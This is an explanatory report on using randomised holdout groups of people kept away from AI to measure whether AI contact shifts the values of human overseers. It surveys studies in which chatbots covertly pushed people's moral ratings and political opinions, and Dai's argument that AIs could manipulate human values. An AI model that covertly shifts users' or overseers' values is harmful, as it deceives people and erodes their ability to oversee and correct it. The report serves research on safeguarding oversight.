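# Unexposed holdout groups as a baseline for detecting value drift in AI overseers

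## What is an unexposed holdout group of overseers, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An unexposed holdout group is a set of people who stay away from artificial intelligence (AI) so that researchers can compare them with similar people who work with it. The comparison is particularly useful for studying people who supervise AI systems, because their judgments train and correct those systems. If contact with AI slowly changes what these supervisors value, the check they provide changes too, perhaps without anyone noticing.

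Suppose a developer recruits several hundred people and randomly assigns them to two panels. The exposed panel judges the output of AI systems with help from an AI assistant. The holdout panel does similar work on material written by people, and its members agree to avoid AI as far as they can, both at work and outside it. Once a year, both panels judge the same dilemmas. In one, a family asks a care assistant to hide a grim diagnosis from an elderly father, and each panellist rates how acceptable it would be to comply, from 0 to 10. Suppose both panels average 4.0 in the first year, and five years later the exposed panel averages 5.2 and the holdout 4.9. The holdout rose by 0.9 points without AI work, so only 0.3 points of the exposed panel's 1.2-point rise are left to attribute to AI. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the holdout's change from the exposed group's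 change over the same period.

An *overseer* is a person whose judgments developers use to train, correct or approve an AI system. *Exposure* is contact with AI, either directly by using it or indirectly by reading its text or dealing with people it has influenced. The first panel consists of *exposed overseers*. The second is the *holdout*, a group of comparable people whom the researchers deliberately keep from AI as a baseline for the first.

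### What overseers do, and the loop they are in

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how humans supervise AI. A model produces text, code or actions, human raters say which outputs they prefer, and developers use those preferences as a training signal. Overseers also have a role after training. AISI expects that when automated filters flag a suspicious action by an AI agent, a human will eventually need to confirm any costly response.

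Models increasingly do work that their judges cannot assess unaided. For example, someone who reads a long program may be unable to tell whether it will run. The usual solution is amplified oversight, in which humans judge AI work with the help of other AI systems. An assistant may point out flaws, or two copies of a strong model may argue opposing sides while a person decides which argument is right. Whether or not this improves accuracy, it increases the overseer's exposure to AI, because the overseer now reads AI commentary as well as the AI work being judged.

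*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on amplified oversight, argues that developers should keep people involved even once AI raters are better, because human values continue to evolve and humans are by definition more accurate about what humans prefer. A good enough AI might replace a human committee by predicting its verdict, but those predictions could only be checked against what people actually go on to say. If AI has meanwhile moved the committee towards the predicted verdict, the two will match, but the match won't show whether the prediction would have been right without that influence.

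Overseers' judgments shape the AI, the AI shapes what overseers read and perhaps what they care about, and their next judgments shape the AI again. This loop can arise without bad intent on anyone's part. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that the system becomes part of the process that generates the signals it is built to optimise. It concludes that a developer who looks only at whether people's expressed preferences are satisfied cannot tell a system that serves people from one that gets their approval by changing what they want.

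An overseer whose values have drifted sees an error and no longer minds it. This is easy to confuse with a loss of skill or attention, which makes overseers miss errors they would still object to. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), for example, describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems that the automated system had missed, or followed its faulty prompts, with error rates of around 55% even when the information needed to catch the error was in front of them. A radiologist with a very accurate AI may likewise slide from reading the scan to confirming the AI's reading.

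The two worries also call for different tests. AISI's main problem on rater error assumes that someone could in theory establish the quality of an output, so a researcher can score overseers against the truth, such as whether the code ran. The care-home dilemma has no correct answer, or at least none that everybody accepts, so a researcher would want to compare overseers with other people instead.

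### Dai's two problems

In a 2018 online post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, described two ways AI might damage human values. The first is unintentional. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and some inputs, known as adversarial examples, make them fail badly. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. He put scare quotes around "aligned" because AIs that faithfully try to help could still cause this damage. They could give people power so fast, or put them in such strange situations, that people's moral development cannot keep up. They could offer pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist. They could also search for moral arguments at our request and find ones that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

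The second problem is deliberate manipulation. When many AIs have different owners, each owner gains by using AI to shift other people's values in a direction that suits the owner. Dai thought attack would be easier than defence. An AI can learn to manipulate because it is simple to measure whether the target has accepted the new values. Defence requires telling manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify that difference. People who think their values are simple and settled also have an advantage over people who are unsure and still want to learn, because they can tell their AI to block any message that might change their values.

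A researcher replying to Dai thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked, because humans can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they do and do not know, which should let them notice when something is misleading them. The researcher granted that quick intuitions about value might well be hopeless in unfamiliar situations, but did not find it obvious that careful reasoning would be, since it had coped with environments very different from the ones in which humans evolved.

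Dai conceded part of this. With enough time and friendly people to talk to, explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgments, though it can be wrong for long stretches, and perhaps only a small fraction of people reason well enough to get there. People can also check intuition and reasoning against each other, and the confusion they feel when the two disagree warns them of a possible error. They get no warning when both err in the same direction, as happens in motivated thinking, or when one is confident enough to override the other. Cults and conspiracy theories show that human persuaders already get past this check. Dai doubted that it would hold against a far stronger optimiser.

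The exchange didn't settle the question, but it shows what a holdout would be for. If people can reliably notice through explicit reasoning that their values have drifted, exposed overseers can be asked whether AI has changed them, and their answers will be informative. If Dai is right, their own reports are the least reliable evidence, and the evidence has to come from people who haven't been exposed to the same influence. Even then, a holdout would catch only part of what Dai feared. New powers and strange situations will affect everyone, including people who never use a chatbot, and any change shared by both groups cancels out when they are compared. The comparison can therefore isolate the effect of contact with AI, but not the effect of living in a world that AI has transformed.

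### Why it is not enough to watch the overseers

People's values change over time whether or not they oversee AI. Testing overseers when they start and again some years later would be cheaper than keeping a holdout group, but it couldn't show how much of the change came from the work. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence from psychology and economics that generations differ according to the security they grew up with, and that older adults give more weight to close relationships and emotional stability. Choosing an option can make people like it better afterwards. Even asking people what they prefer can alter the answer, so a yearly questionnaire is itself a small intervention. Five years of news can also change people's views, so a before-and-after difference has many possible causes. A holdout group that ages through the same years, follows the same events and fills in the same questionnaire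 should be subject to most of these causes too, so comparing the two groups should remove most of their effects.

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, offer a small worked case. They had 63 researchers at Duke University rate six AI-generated research ideas and one idea written by humans, then do it again, typically about three weeks later. The human-written idea was the same both times, though nobody had told the participants so. Between rounds the team tuned its AI system to the first set of ratings and let it select the second batch of AI ideas. The new batch seemed to be an improvement. But the unchanged idea had also gone up, by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, and once the team allowed for that shift the gain from tuning disappeared. (The 0.44 is itself shaky: the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been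 no average shift at all.)

The ratings of the repeated idea showed that standards might have moved, but not why. Zhang and colleagues suggest familiarity with the rating form, wider reading, or a baseline altered by all the AI ideas the participants had seen, and they acknowledge that their design cannot fully isolate the last of these. Every participant had read AI ideas, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. A second group that rated the same human-written idea among other human-written ones would have served as a small holdout group.

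A model from Google DeepMind makes the logic exact. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, represent a person's values as a point in space, V, and let four things move it at each step:

change in V = random exploration + social influence + individual learning + AI influence

Social influence pulls a person's values, V, towards the average of their neighbours' values, and learning pulls V towards whatever values suit current conditions. The AI term is α(M − V), where M is the assistant's picture of the user's values and α is the strength of its pull. A before-and-after test of overseers measures only the sum of all the terms. Everyone in the model has an assistant, but setting α to zero for some people represents a holdout group. If the two groups start out alike and live among similar people, then early on their social and learning terms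 match on average, the random terms average out, and subtracting the holdout's change from the exposed group's leaves the AI term. Once the groups' values differ, their social and learning terms differ too, so the gap between the groups also includes the indirect effects of contact with AI. If holdout members have exposed friends, the social term passes some AI influence to them as well. When this spillover pulls the holdout in the same direction as the exposed group, it makes the gap smaller than it should be.

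The model also points to an effect that a before-and-after test would miss. The assistant updates M as a running average of what the user has valued, so M lags behind the user's current values. When conditions change and people begin to adapt, the assistant pulls the user back towards their earlier values. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger value lock-in. If the exposed overseers in the two-panel example instead went from 4.0 to 4.1 while the holdout went from 4.0 to 4.9, the exposed overseers would look steady on their own, but they would be 0.8 points short of where they would probably have been without exposure. Real overseers may not behave like this, since the model assumes a personal assistant that copies its user, and the systems overseers judge may pull their values in a different direction.

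The method works only if the two groups are comparable, which is why the example assigns people by lot instead of using people who already avoid AI as the holdout group. In a Pew Research Center survey (2026), 83% of American adults who never use chatbots cited lack of interest as a reason, 79% cited worry about their personal information, and 76% cited distrust of the answers. People with those attitudes very likely differed from enthusiastic users before chatbots existed, and may well have changed differently since.

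Not every control group can serve as an unexposed holdout. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes a study in which people discussed policy questions with an AI, and their views tended to move in the same direction as those of people who had debated the questions with one another. The control group also talked to a chatbot. That was sensible, because the researchers wanted to separate the effect of discussing the topic from that of chatting with a machine, but it left the study without an unexposed group.

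### Drift without a verdict

*Value drift* here means a lasting change in what a person judges good, bad or more important, whether for better or worse. "Lasting" excludes the variation that appears whenever people answer the same question twice. The researchers in the Duke study agreed with their own earlier ratings only moderately well, yet the relative weight they gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria held steady. A harsher or milder mark on one occasion is therefore weak evidence of drift, much weaker than a lasting change in how a person ranks the criteria would be.

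The definition is deliberately neutral. Kanwal and Tran hold that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and they warn that a no-intervention baseline is a poor guide where people's existing preferences already reflect discrimination or addiction. Tomašev and colleagues go further and count frozen values as a failure, since a person held to present values may miss the experiences through which people come to value new things. For example, an overseer might gain from years of AI-assisted casework a better understanding of why patients want the truth about their illness, which the holdout group would lack. A gap between the panels shows that contact with AI made a difference, but not whether that difference was bad.

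### How far the idea has got

No developer or research institute appears to have published a protocol for an unexposed holdout of overseers, and no running programme is known. AISI's agenda lists many open problems in human supervision, such as weighting raters by their confidence and keeping auditors alert through long runs of harmless cases, but it does not list a comparison group without AI. One participant in the 2018 discussion suggested that an AI might answer to "humans in some safe environment" instead of humans as they are. That proposal goes further than a holdout, because it would give the sheltered people authority over the AI. With a holdout, the exposed overseers keep making the decisions, and the holdout group is used only to measure them.

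The closest thing to a design is *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, which proposes a six-month trial with 600 to 900 adults. One group would use a chatbot freely, another would use a version prompted to give balanced perspectives, and a control group would have no access to the designated tool. But the proposal concerns the political attitudes of ordinary users, and its control group would keep its normal media diet, which now contains a good deal of AI text.

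The two-panel design therefore combines parts made for other purposes. The fixed item that people judge again comes from the Duke study, the separation of AI influence from other causes comes from Tomašev and colleagues, and the control group without access comes from the trial outline. The overall framework comes from Kanwal and Tran, who measure influence as the distance between the preferences people would be expected to have under a given AI policy and those they would have under a reference policy. They leave the choice of reference open, but say it might sometimes be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.

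A holdout would provide the missing baseline using living people, but as the tutor example shows, somebody would still have to decide how those people should work. Exposed overseers have an AI assistant that explains and argues. If the holdout works alone, the difference between the panels mixes the effect of AI with the effect of having any help at all. Giving the holdout human assistants would separate the two effects, but it would also mean paying those assistants.

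## Does contact with AI change people's values?

Conversations with AI can change people's moral judgments, and some of those changes last for weeks, but they aren't necessarily value drift. Value drift would be a change in how someone ranks values such as harmony and honesty that shows in many different cases and is still there months later. Suppose an overseer discusses the care-home dilemma with an AI. If she decides that hiding the father's diagnosis is acceptable but thinks as before about everything else, she has changed her verdict on one issue. If the conversation leads her to put family harmony above honesty in the next case too, but the effect wears off within hours, her priorities have shifted only temporarily.

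Researchers have changed people's verdicts through contact with AI many times, and have recorded a temporary shift in priorities at least once. None of the studies described here shows lasting drift, but they suggest how large an effect a comparison with a holdout group would have to detect, and how long researchers would have to wait before calling a change drift.

### A shift that lasted one task

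*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports the most direct test of priorities. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults read a real request for advice, such as one from a person choosing between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wants to live. They wrote their advice and then completed a third of a standard values questionnaire, based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, rating from 1 to 6 how much they resembled people with various goals. In the second round only, three-quarters of the participants spent up to ten minutes discussing the request with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told each model to act as a "thinking partner" that helps people reason without recommending a decision or arguing for any value. The remaining quarter read a fixed text instead.

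The main score was the average rating of personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus the average rating of social values, such as tradition and care for others. The researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing each AI group's change since the first round with the reading group's change. By this measure, the score rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. These are increases of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores vary between people. Most of the rise came from values related to ambition and influence, while ratings of concern for others changed little. In the third round, participants worked on a new request without AI for about six minutes. By the end of that round, the differences from the reading group were between −0.06 and 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

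The reading group was also exposed to AI, because its text blended passages written by the same three models and carried the same "AI assistant" label. That suits a study of conversation, but it means that the 0.31 to 0.43 points measure what talking with AI adds to reading AI text, and leave out any effect of the reading itself. The reading group's score also moved towards personal focus from round to round. Between the second and third rounds it rose by about 0.11 points while the conversation groups fell back by 0.20 to 0.27, so roughly a third of the narrowing of the gap came from the reading group's rise. Perhaps anyone who thinks about three such requests in a row moves that way, or perhaps AI text works more slowly than AI conversation. A group that saw no AI at any stage would have separated the two explanations. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than the reading,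 so some of the effect may come from the extra time spent thinking.

Models from three companies shifted people's priorities in the same direction, though nobody had chosen that direction. A developer therefore could not rely on a mix of assistants to cancel out their influence on overseers. Rahman and colleagues also found that, relative to the reading group, people who had talked to AI had become more alike in how strongly they held their priorities, though not in which ones they put first. This difference was present in the third round, when average priorities had nearly returned to where they started. A holdout comparison should therefore include the spread of scores as well as the mean.

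### Moral ratings two weeks later

A thinking partner has no target. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, gave their chatbot one. They had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate eight everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the cases the chatbot discussed the wrong and tried, without admitting it, to move the rating. For the other four it made small talk about something like cats and dogs. Participants rated each case again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more two weeks later. The average ratings were:

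| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk only (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The raw ratings are safer to rely on than the standardised effects, because the paper reports one of those effects as 2.069 in its abstract and 2.269 in its body. The raw ratings just after the conversation and at follow-up did not differ significantly, so they give little support to the abstract's claim that the effect grew over the two weeks.

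A more serious weakness of the design is that the chatbot pushed ratings in the direction they tend to move anyway. It argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5, so apart from the occasional rating of exactly 5, it always pushed towards the middle of the scale. A person who gives a 9 has often gone a little above their usual view and will tend to give a lower number next time, even if nobody has spoken to them. This is called regression to the mean. The steady average for the small-talk cases doesn't rule it out, because that average mixes high ratings, which would fall, with low ones, which would rise.

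Teng and colleagues answer by splitting the small-talk cases at the midpoint and comparing cases that started on the same side of it. Immediately after the conversation, the small-talk cases had not moved significantly in either half, while the discussed cases had, so the immediate effect looks real. The answer is weaker for the two-week result. Small-talk cases that had started above 5 fell significantly between the second and third ratings, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. They point out that the ratings the chatbot had lowered held steady over the same two weeks. But if other high ratings were falling without the chatbot's influence, the gap it had opened was partly closing. The decisive test would compare the change from first rating to last in cases with the same starting point, but the researchers tested the two intervals only separately.

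At most, the results show that the participants changed their verdicts on particular cases. They re-rated the same cases, so it is unknown whether they would have judged a new case of favouritism differently. Their views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed much less consistently.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring general values. Its 124 participants first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they judged them again while discussing each one with a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from the greatest overall benefit. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more. The researchers used the pattern of answers to score each person separately on attachment to rules and concern with consequences. Each chatbot raised the score for the theory it reasoned from and left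 the other score roughly unchanged. The two groups differed by 0.90 SD on rules and 0.98 SD on consequences just after the conversations, and by 0.53 and 0.73 SD two weeks later.

This first experiment had no group without AI, although each group served as a rough comparison for the other, since the consequences chatbot hardly changed people's attachment to rules and vice versa. A harder problem is that participants saw the same dilemmas each time, so they may have remembered some of the conclusions they had reached with the chatbot without adopting the principle behind them. A second experiment by Lyu and colleagues is evidence against that, because the shift carried over to people's views on contested public policies. But the evidence that the shift lasts comes from the first experiment. Drift would require a shift that both carries over to other questions and lasts in the same people,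 for much longer than two weeks.

Some lasting effects are not worrying. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a guided conversation with AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The gain was 0.41 SD relative to a control group and was just as large after two weeks.

### Writing with an assistant that has opinions

Overseers often write as well as rate, for instance to explain why one answer is better than another, and an AI may offer to finish their sentences. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) found in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* that a writing assistant with a built-in opinion about social media changed both what people wrote on the subject and how they answered a survey afterwards.

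Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up with two further experiments, described in Dolan (2026), *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some received autocomplete suggestions that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments first. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so the influence did not come only from the arguments. The roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted towards the AI's position.

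The second experiment recorded 1,097 people's opinions on topics such as the death penalty weeks before they wrote an essay. Those who wrote with the assistant moved towards the AI's position, while those who wrote alone did not. The people who wrote alone saw no AI text during the task, unlike the readers in the values study, so they are a better baseline, though only for the time it took to write the essay. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after the task, made no difference. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This is evidence that people can't notice when something is influencing them, which is the question Dai raised. However, the experiments measured only short-term effects.

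*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already determined which ideas they would consider. Amplified oversight puts overseers in a similar position. Someone who reads an AI's list of flaws in a piece of work may check and rightly accept every item, but never think about a flaw the list leaves out. The comparison is loose, since the study was not strictly causal and its assistant was opinionated by design.

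A direct counterargument can be enough to change someone's moral judgment. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), after an AI argued the other side, 32% of participants changed their answer to one classic dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several, and 37% changed their answer to another. No group heard a counterargument from a human, so the study can't show that the AI was more persuasive than a person would have been.

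### What remains after months

The longest follow-up concerns political opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain discussed a policy with either an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 15 minutes, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of them rated their agreement again. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders, who included champion debaters, had an initial effect of 7.3 points, which was no longer detectable at the follow-up.

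An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, about 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% was left. The two studies used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of a persuasive effect fades within weeks while a small part fades very slowly. That small part could add up over years of contact.

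There are theoretical reasons to expect contact with AI to change people's values. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, argue that a user and an AI adapt to each other over many conversations. In their account, the user asks a narrower range of questions, considers fewer alternatives and grows more confident without learning anything new, and may pass these habits on to people who don't use AI. They present these ideas as conjectures to test.

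The best test so far of whether AI persuasion builds up over time found a small effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation that some of the other participants had at the end. Weekly surveys showed no clear build-up. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the topic heard the argument more often but were no more persuaded.

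This counts against the idea that small influences add up, but it is weaker evidence about overseers, who may read AI commentary on the question at hand all day. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the argument. When Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that spoke well of it, the effect was larger, at 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. Both comparison groups in the main experiment also used the chatbot for eight weeks, without the hidden instruction, so any effect of ordinary AI use on everyone's opinions would have cancelled out in the comparison.

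Other trials have followed repeated use, but they measured how people feel about AI and about each other, not what they think is right. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that 28 days of daily ChatGPT conversations shifted people's preferences between AI and human support. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people over five days of relationship advice and found that several changes in how they saw the AI came mainly from repeated contact, whether or not the AI had personal information about them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) came closest to having a holdout group, comparing people who had twelve AI conversations over three weeks with people who had none and only filled in the first and last surveys. A change in whom people prefer to consult is not in itself a change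 in their values, though an overseer who comes to prefer AI advice to a colleague's will have more exposure, which could matter later.

### What a holdout would have to detect

None of these studies used professional overseers. Their participants were mostly members of the public recruited through survey platforms, a university or voter lists. Overseers might be harder to influence, because many follow written guidelines and have seen hundreds of similar cases, or easier, because they have far more contact with AI than anyone in these experiments. These figures are therefore an unreliable starting point for planning a holdout.

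The differences in general moral leanings that remained after two weeks, 0.53 and 0.73 SD, are towards the upper end of the range. They came from chatbots that argued for one moral theory through 20 dilemmas in a row. An ordinary oversight tool isn't instructed to do this, so its effect is probably smaller. The 0.034 SD from eight weeks of passing remarks and the 1.9 points left over from a political conversation are at the lower end. If answers on that 100-point scale had an SD of 25 points, 1.9 points would be a little under 0.08 SD. The two-panel example is also near the lower end. In a pilot study by Teng and colleagues, ratings of a single case had an SD of between 2 and 3 points on the nine-point scale. If ratings of the care-home dilemma vary about as much, the 0.3 points left to attribute to AI are roughly 0.1 SD. A holdout that could detect only half an SD would pick up the effect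 of a chatbot that argued for a moral theory but would probably miss anything subtler, and detecting 0.1 SD takes many more people.

It is harder to tell how long a shift lasts, because overseers work with AI every day. A shift that would fade in minutes may persist if each new case renews it. It would then affect every judgment that goes into training, and the AI would learn the same thing as if the overseers' values had changed permanently. The developer therefore needs to test the exposed panel twice, once during normal work and once after a long break from AI. If the panel differs from the holdout at work but not after the break, the shifts are temporary, and the developer can respond by changing how people work, for example by having overseers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Science News reports that Mor Naaman, one of the autocomplete researchers, does something similar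 when he writes, turning to AI only after putting down his own thoughts.

A difference that persists after the break from AI is more likely to be value drift, provided the break is long enough and the test includes unfamiliar cases. A few weeks is too short, because persuasion on a single issue can last longer than that. Without unfamiliar cases, researchers could mistake remembered verdicts for a change in values. Few working overseers could avoid AI for several months, so researchers might have to test former overseers, who may differ from those still in the job.

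## What have long-term holdout groups at technology platforms shown?

Technology platforms have run holdout groups for years at a time, as a test for value drift would require. Their holdouts go without adverts or new features rather than without AI, and the companies mostly measure clicks and hours of use. But they similarly need to find out what long exposure to something has done to people while everything else around those people keeps changing.

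### Why platforms hold people back

Platforms usually test a change with an A/B test, randomly giving some users the new version and others the old one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, reports that these tests typically last between three days and three months. If the new version does better, the platform gives it to everyone, including the control group, which leaves no one to compare with.

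In the usual arrangement, as Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group* describes it, a company excludes 1% to 5% of users from every new feature in some part of its product and compares them with everyone else at regular intervals. The difference measures the combined effect of all the launches, which separate tests can miss. For example, a new welcome screen and a new recommendation system might each do well alone, but the screen might lead people to expect something the recommendations don't provide. Spotify reports that its own holdouts have revealed changes that looked good individually but did harm together, though it gives no figures and sells a testing product.

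Holdouts also detect slow changes in users' behaviour. Sigerson and colleagues describe how Facebook switched off, for a random group of users, some of the rules that push low-quality posts down the feed, such as those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a holdout group. In both cases a test of a few weeks would have favoured the lower-quality material.

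Such reversals are uncommon. Most experts at the workshop did not consider them a prevalent concern, and they suspected that the published literature exaggerates them because they make interesting stories. Netflix researchers looked back at 200 tests and found that the decision they would have made after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. This is only moderately reassuring, because two months is still short and companies tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the tests that run long are not a representative sample. The known reversals are also concentrated in a few areas, including the quality of what people see. Users need time to learn whether a feed is worth reading, just as overseers probably need time to learn how far to trust an AI assistant.

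More often, an effect keeps its direction but changes in size. On its news homepage, Microsoft once replaced a button that led to Outlook.com with one that opened its Mail app, and clicks on the button rose by 28%. The increase then shrank rapidly over the following days. In *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues believe people clicked because they were confused and stopped once they understood the change. A difference between exposed overseers and a holdout in the first weeks could likewise come from a new tool being unfamiliar.

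### Facebook's users without adverts

Facebook has shown no adverts to a random group of users since 2013. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group made up 0.5% of all users in 2022, which would be about 14.5 million people. The company maintains the group to check that its systems are running as expected. It assigns users based on a scrambled version of the ID number they receive on joining, so assignment is unrelated to their characteristics. Users stay in the same group for as long as they use Facebook, and they don't know which group they are in.

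In the spring of 2022 the researchers surveyed 53,166 users in 13 countries, of whom 13,449 were in the no-ads group. They offered each user one of nine amounts between $5 and $100, chosen at random, to give up Facebook for a month. Anyone who accepted had a small chance of getting the offer for real, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. From the share who refused each amount, the researchers estimated the amount at which half would accept. This was $31.95 a month in the no-ads group and $31.04 among users who saw ads, a difference small enough to be chance.

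The minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a study of this size would usually find, was $3.18 a month, or about 10% of the valuation. Adverts are therefore unlikely to have a large effect on how much people value Facebook, but the survey could easily have missed an effect of a dollar or two a month.

Users with adverts did behave differently, spending 9.4% less time on Facebook in the week before the survey than users without them. A researcher might therefore have concluded that adverts put people off Facebook or that they hardly mattered, depending on whether the study measured time or valuations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that adverts may send people to other sites, or take the place of more absorbing posts. Tests of overseers could produce similarly conflicting results. An exposed panel might come to spend less time on each case but still rank honesty and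 harmony as before, so researchers would have to decide beforehand which measure counts as evidence of drift.

The holdout was not completely free of adverts either, because its members could still see video adverts and display adverts on the website. In a revised version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) also report that the median respondent in both groups had used Facebook for more than 11 years. At least half of the no-ads respondents must therefore have joined by 2011, two years before the holdout began. The claim in both versions that everyone in the group had gone without adverts from the start can't be true unless Facebook had already been keeping adverts from these people. A short exposure a decade earlier probably made little difference to how much people valued Facebook in 2022, but it might matter more in a study of values, where an early influence could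 outlast later ones.

The design has two other limits. First, users received either the normal number of adverts or almost none, so the comparison can't show what half as many would do. Second, the users who saw almost none still lived in a world that advertising had shaped, including the products on sale and the posts that businesses put up. This second limit, which also applies to a holdout of overseers, means the survey estimates what would happen to one person who stopped seeing adverts, rather than what would happen if adverts disappeared.

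If adverts had driven the most irritated users away, those who remained would have seemed more contented than the original group. The researchers found little sign of this, since the median time on Facebook differed between the groups by only 11 days. But 3.1% of the survey invitations shown to no-ads users led to a completed survey, against 2.4% for the others, and the researchers used weights to correct for differences in who responded. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* that in long experiments such problems may affect the result more than the change being tested. A panel of a few hundred overseers would be much easier to distort, because a dozen similar people leaving could move its average.

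### How Google separated learning from the adverts themselves

Researchers in Google's search advertising group wanted to know whether people learn to ignore adverts, which they call ads blindness, or become readier to click on them, which they call ads sightedness. An ordinary A/B test can't answer this. A group that sees more adverts will click on more of them simply because there are more to click, even if its members are gradually losing interest. The difference between the groups therefore has two parts:

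difference during the test = immediate effect of the new adverts + learned effect

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that the learned effect is often much the smaller part. The immediate effect also shifts with the season and with other updates to the system, and even a small shift can hide the learning. They found it basically impossible to correct for these shifts with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment instead. Their post-period method has four steps:

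1. Google randomly divides web browsers, which it recognises by small files called cookies, into two groups. Both see the usual adverts for a while, to check that they behave alike.
2. One group then sees the changed adverts, typically for about three months, while the other continues with the usual ones.
3. Both groups go back to the usual adverts.
4. The researchers compare how the groups respond in this last period. Both now see the same thing, so the immediate effect is zero, and any difference that remains is learned behaviour.

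Suppose both groups now see identical pages, but the group that used to see more adverts clicks on adverts 3% less often than the other. The pages can't explain this difference, so it measures ads blindness. However, the researchers get no result until the treatment ends.

The cookie-day method gives results while the experiment is still running. Google keeps a large pool of browsers on the usual adverts. Each day it shows the changed adverts to a new random sample from the pool, for that day only. The researchers compare this sample, which has hardly seen the changed adverts before, with a group that has seen them for weeks. The immediate effect is the same for both groups, so subtracting one group's clicks from the other's leaves the learned effect.

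The researchers used this method to follow ten changes to the number or ranking of adverts. Each time, people's willingness to click moved quickly at first and then more slowly towards a new level. Their 2015 paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, attributes the direction of this movement to the quality of the adverts people had already seen or clicked on. In 2011 Google changed the auction that ranks its search adverts to give more weight to whether people are satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Results from a short test might well have supported showing more adverts, so the long studies affected decisions about the company's main source of income.

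Both methods can be adapted for overseers. Testing the exposed panel after a long break from AI serves as a post-period, because both panels then judge the same cases without an AI assistant.

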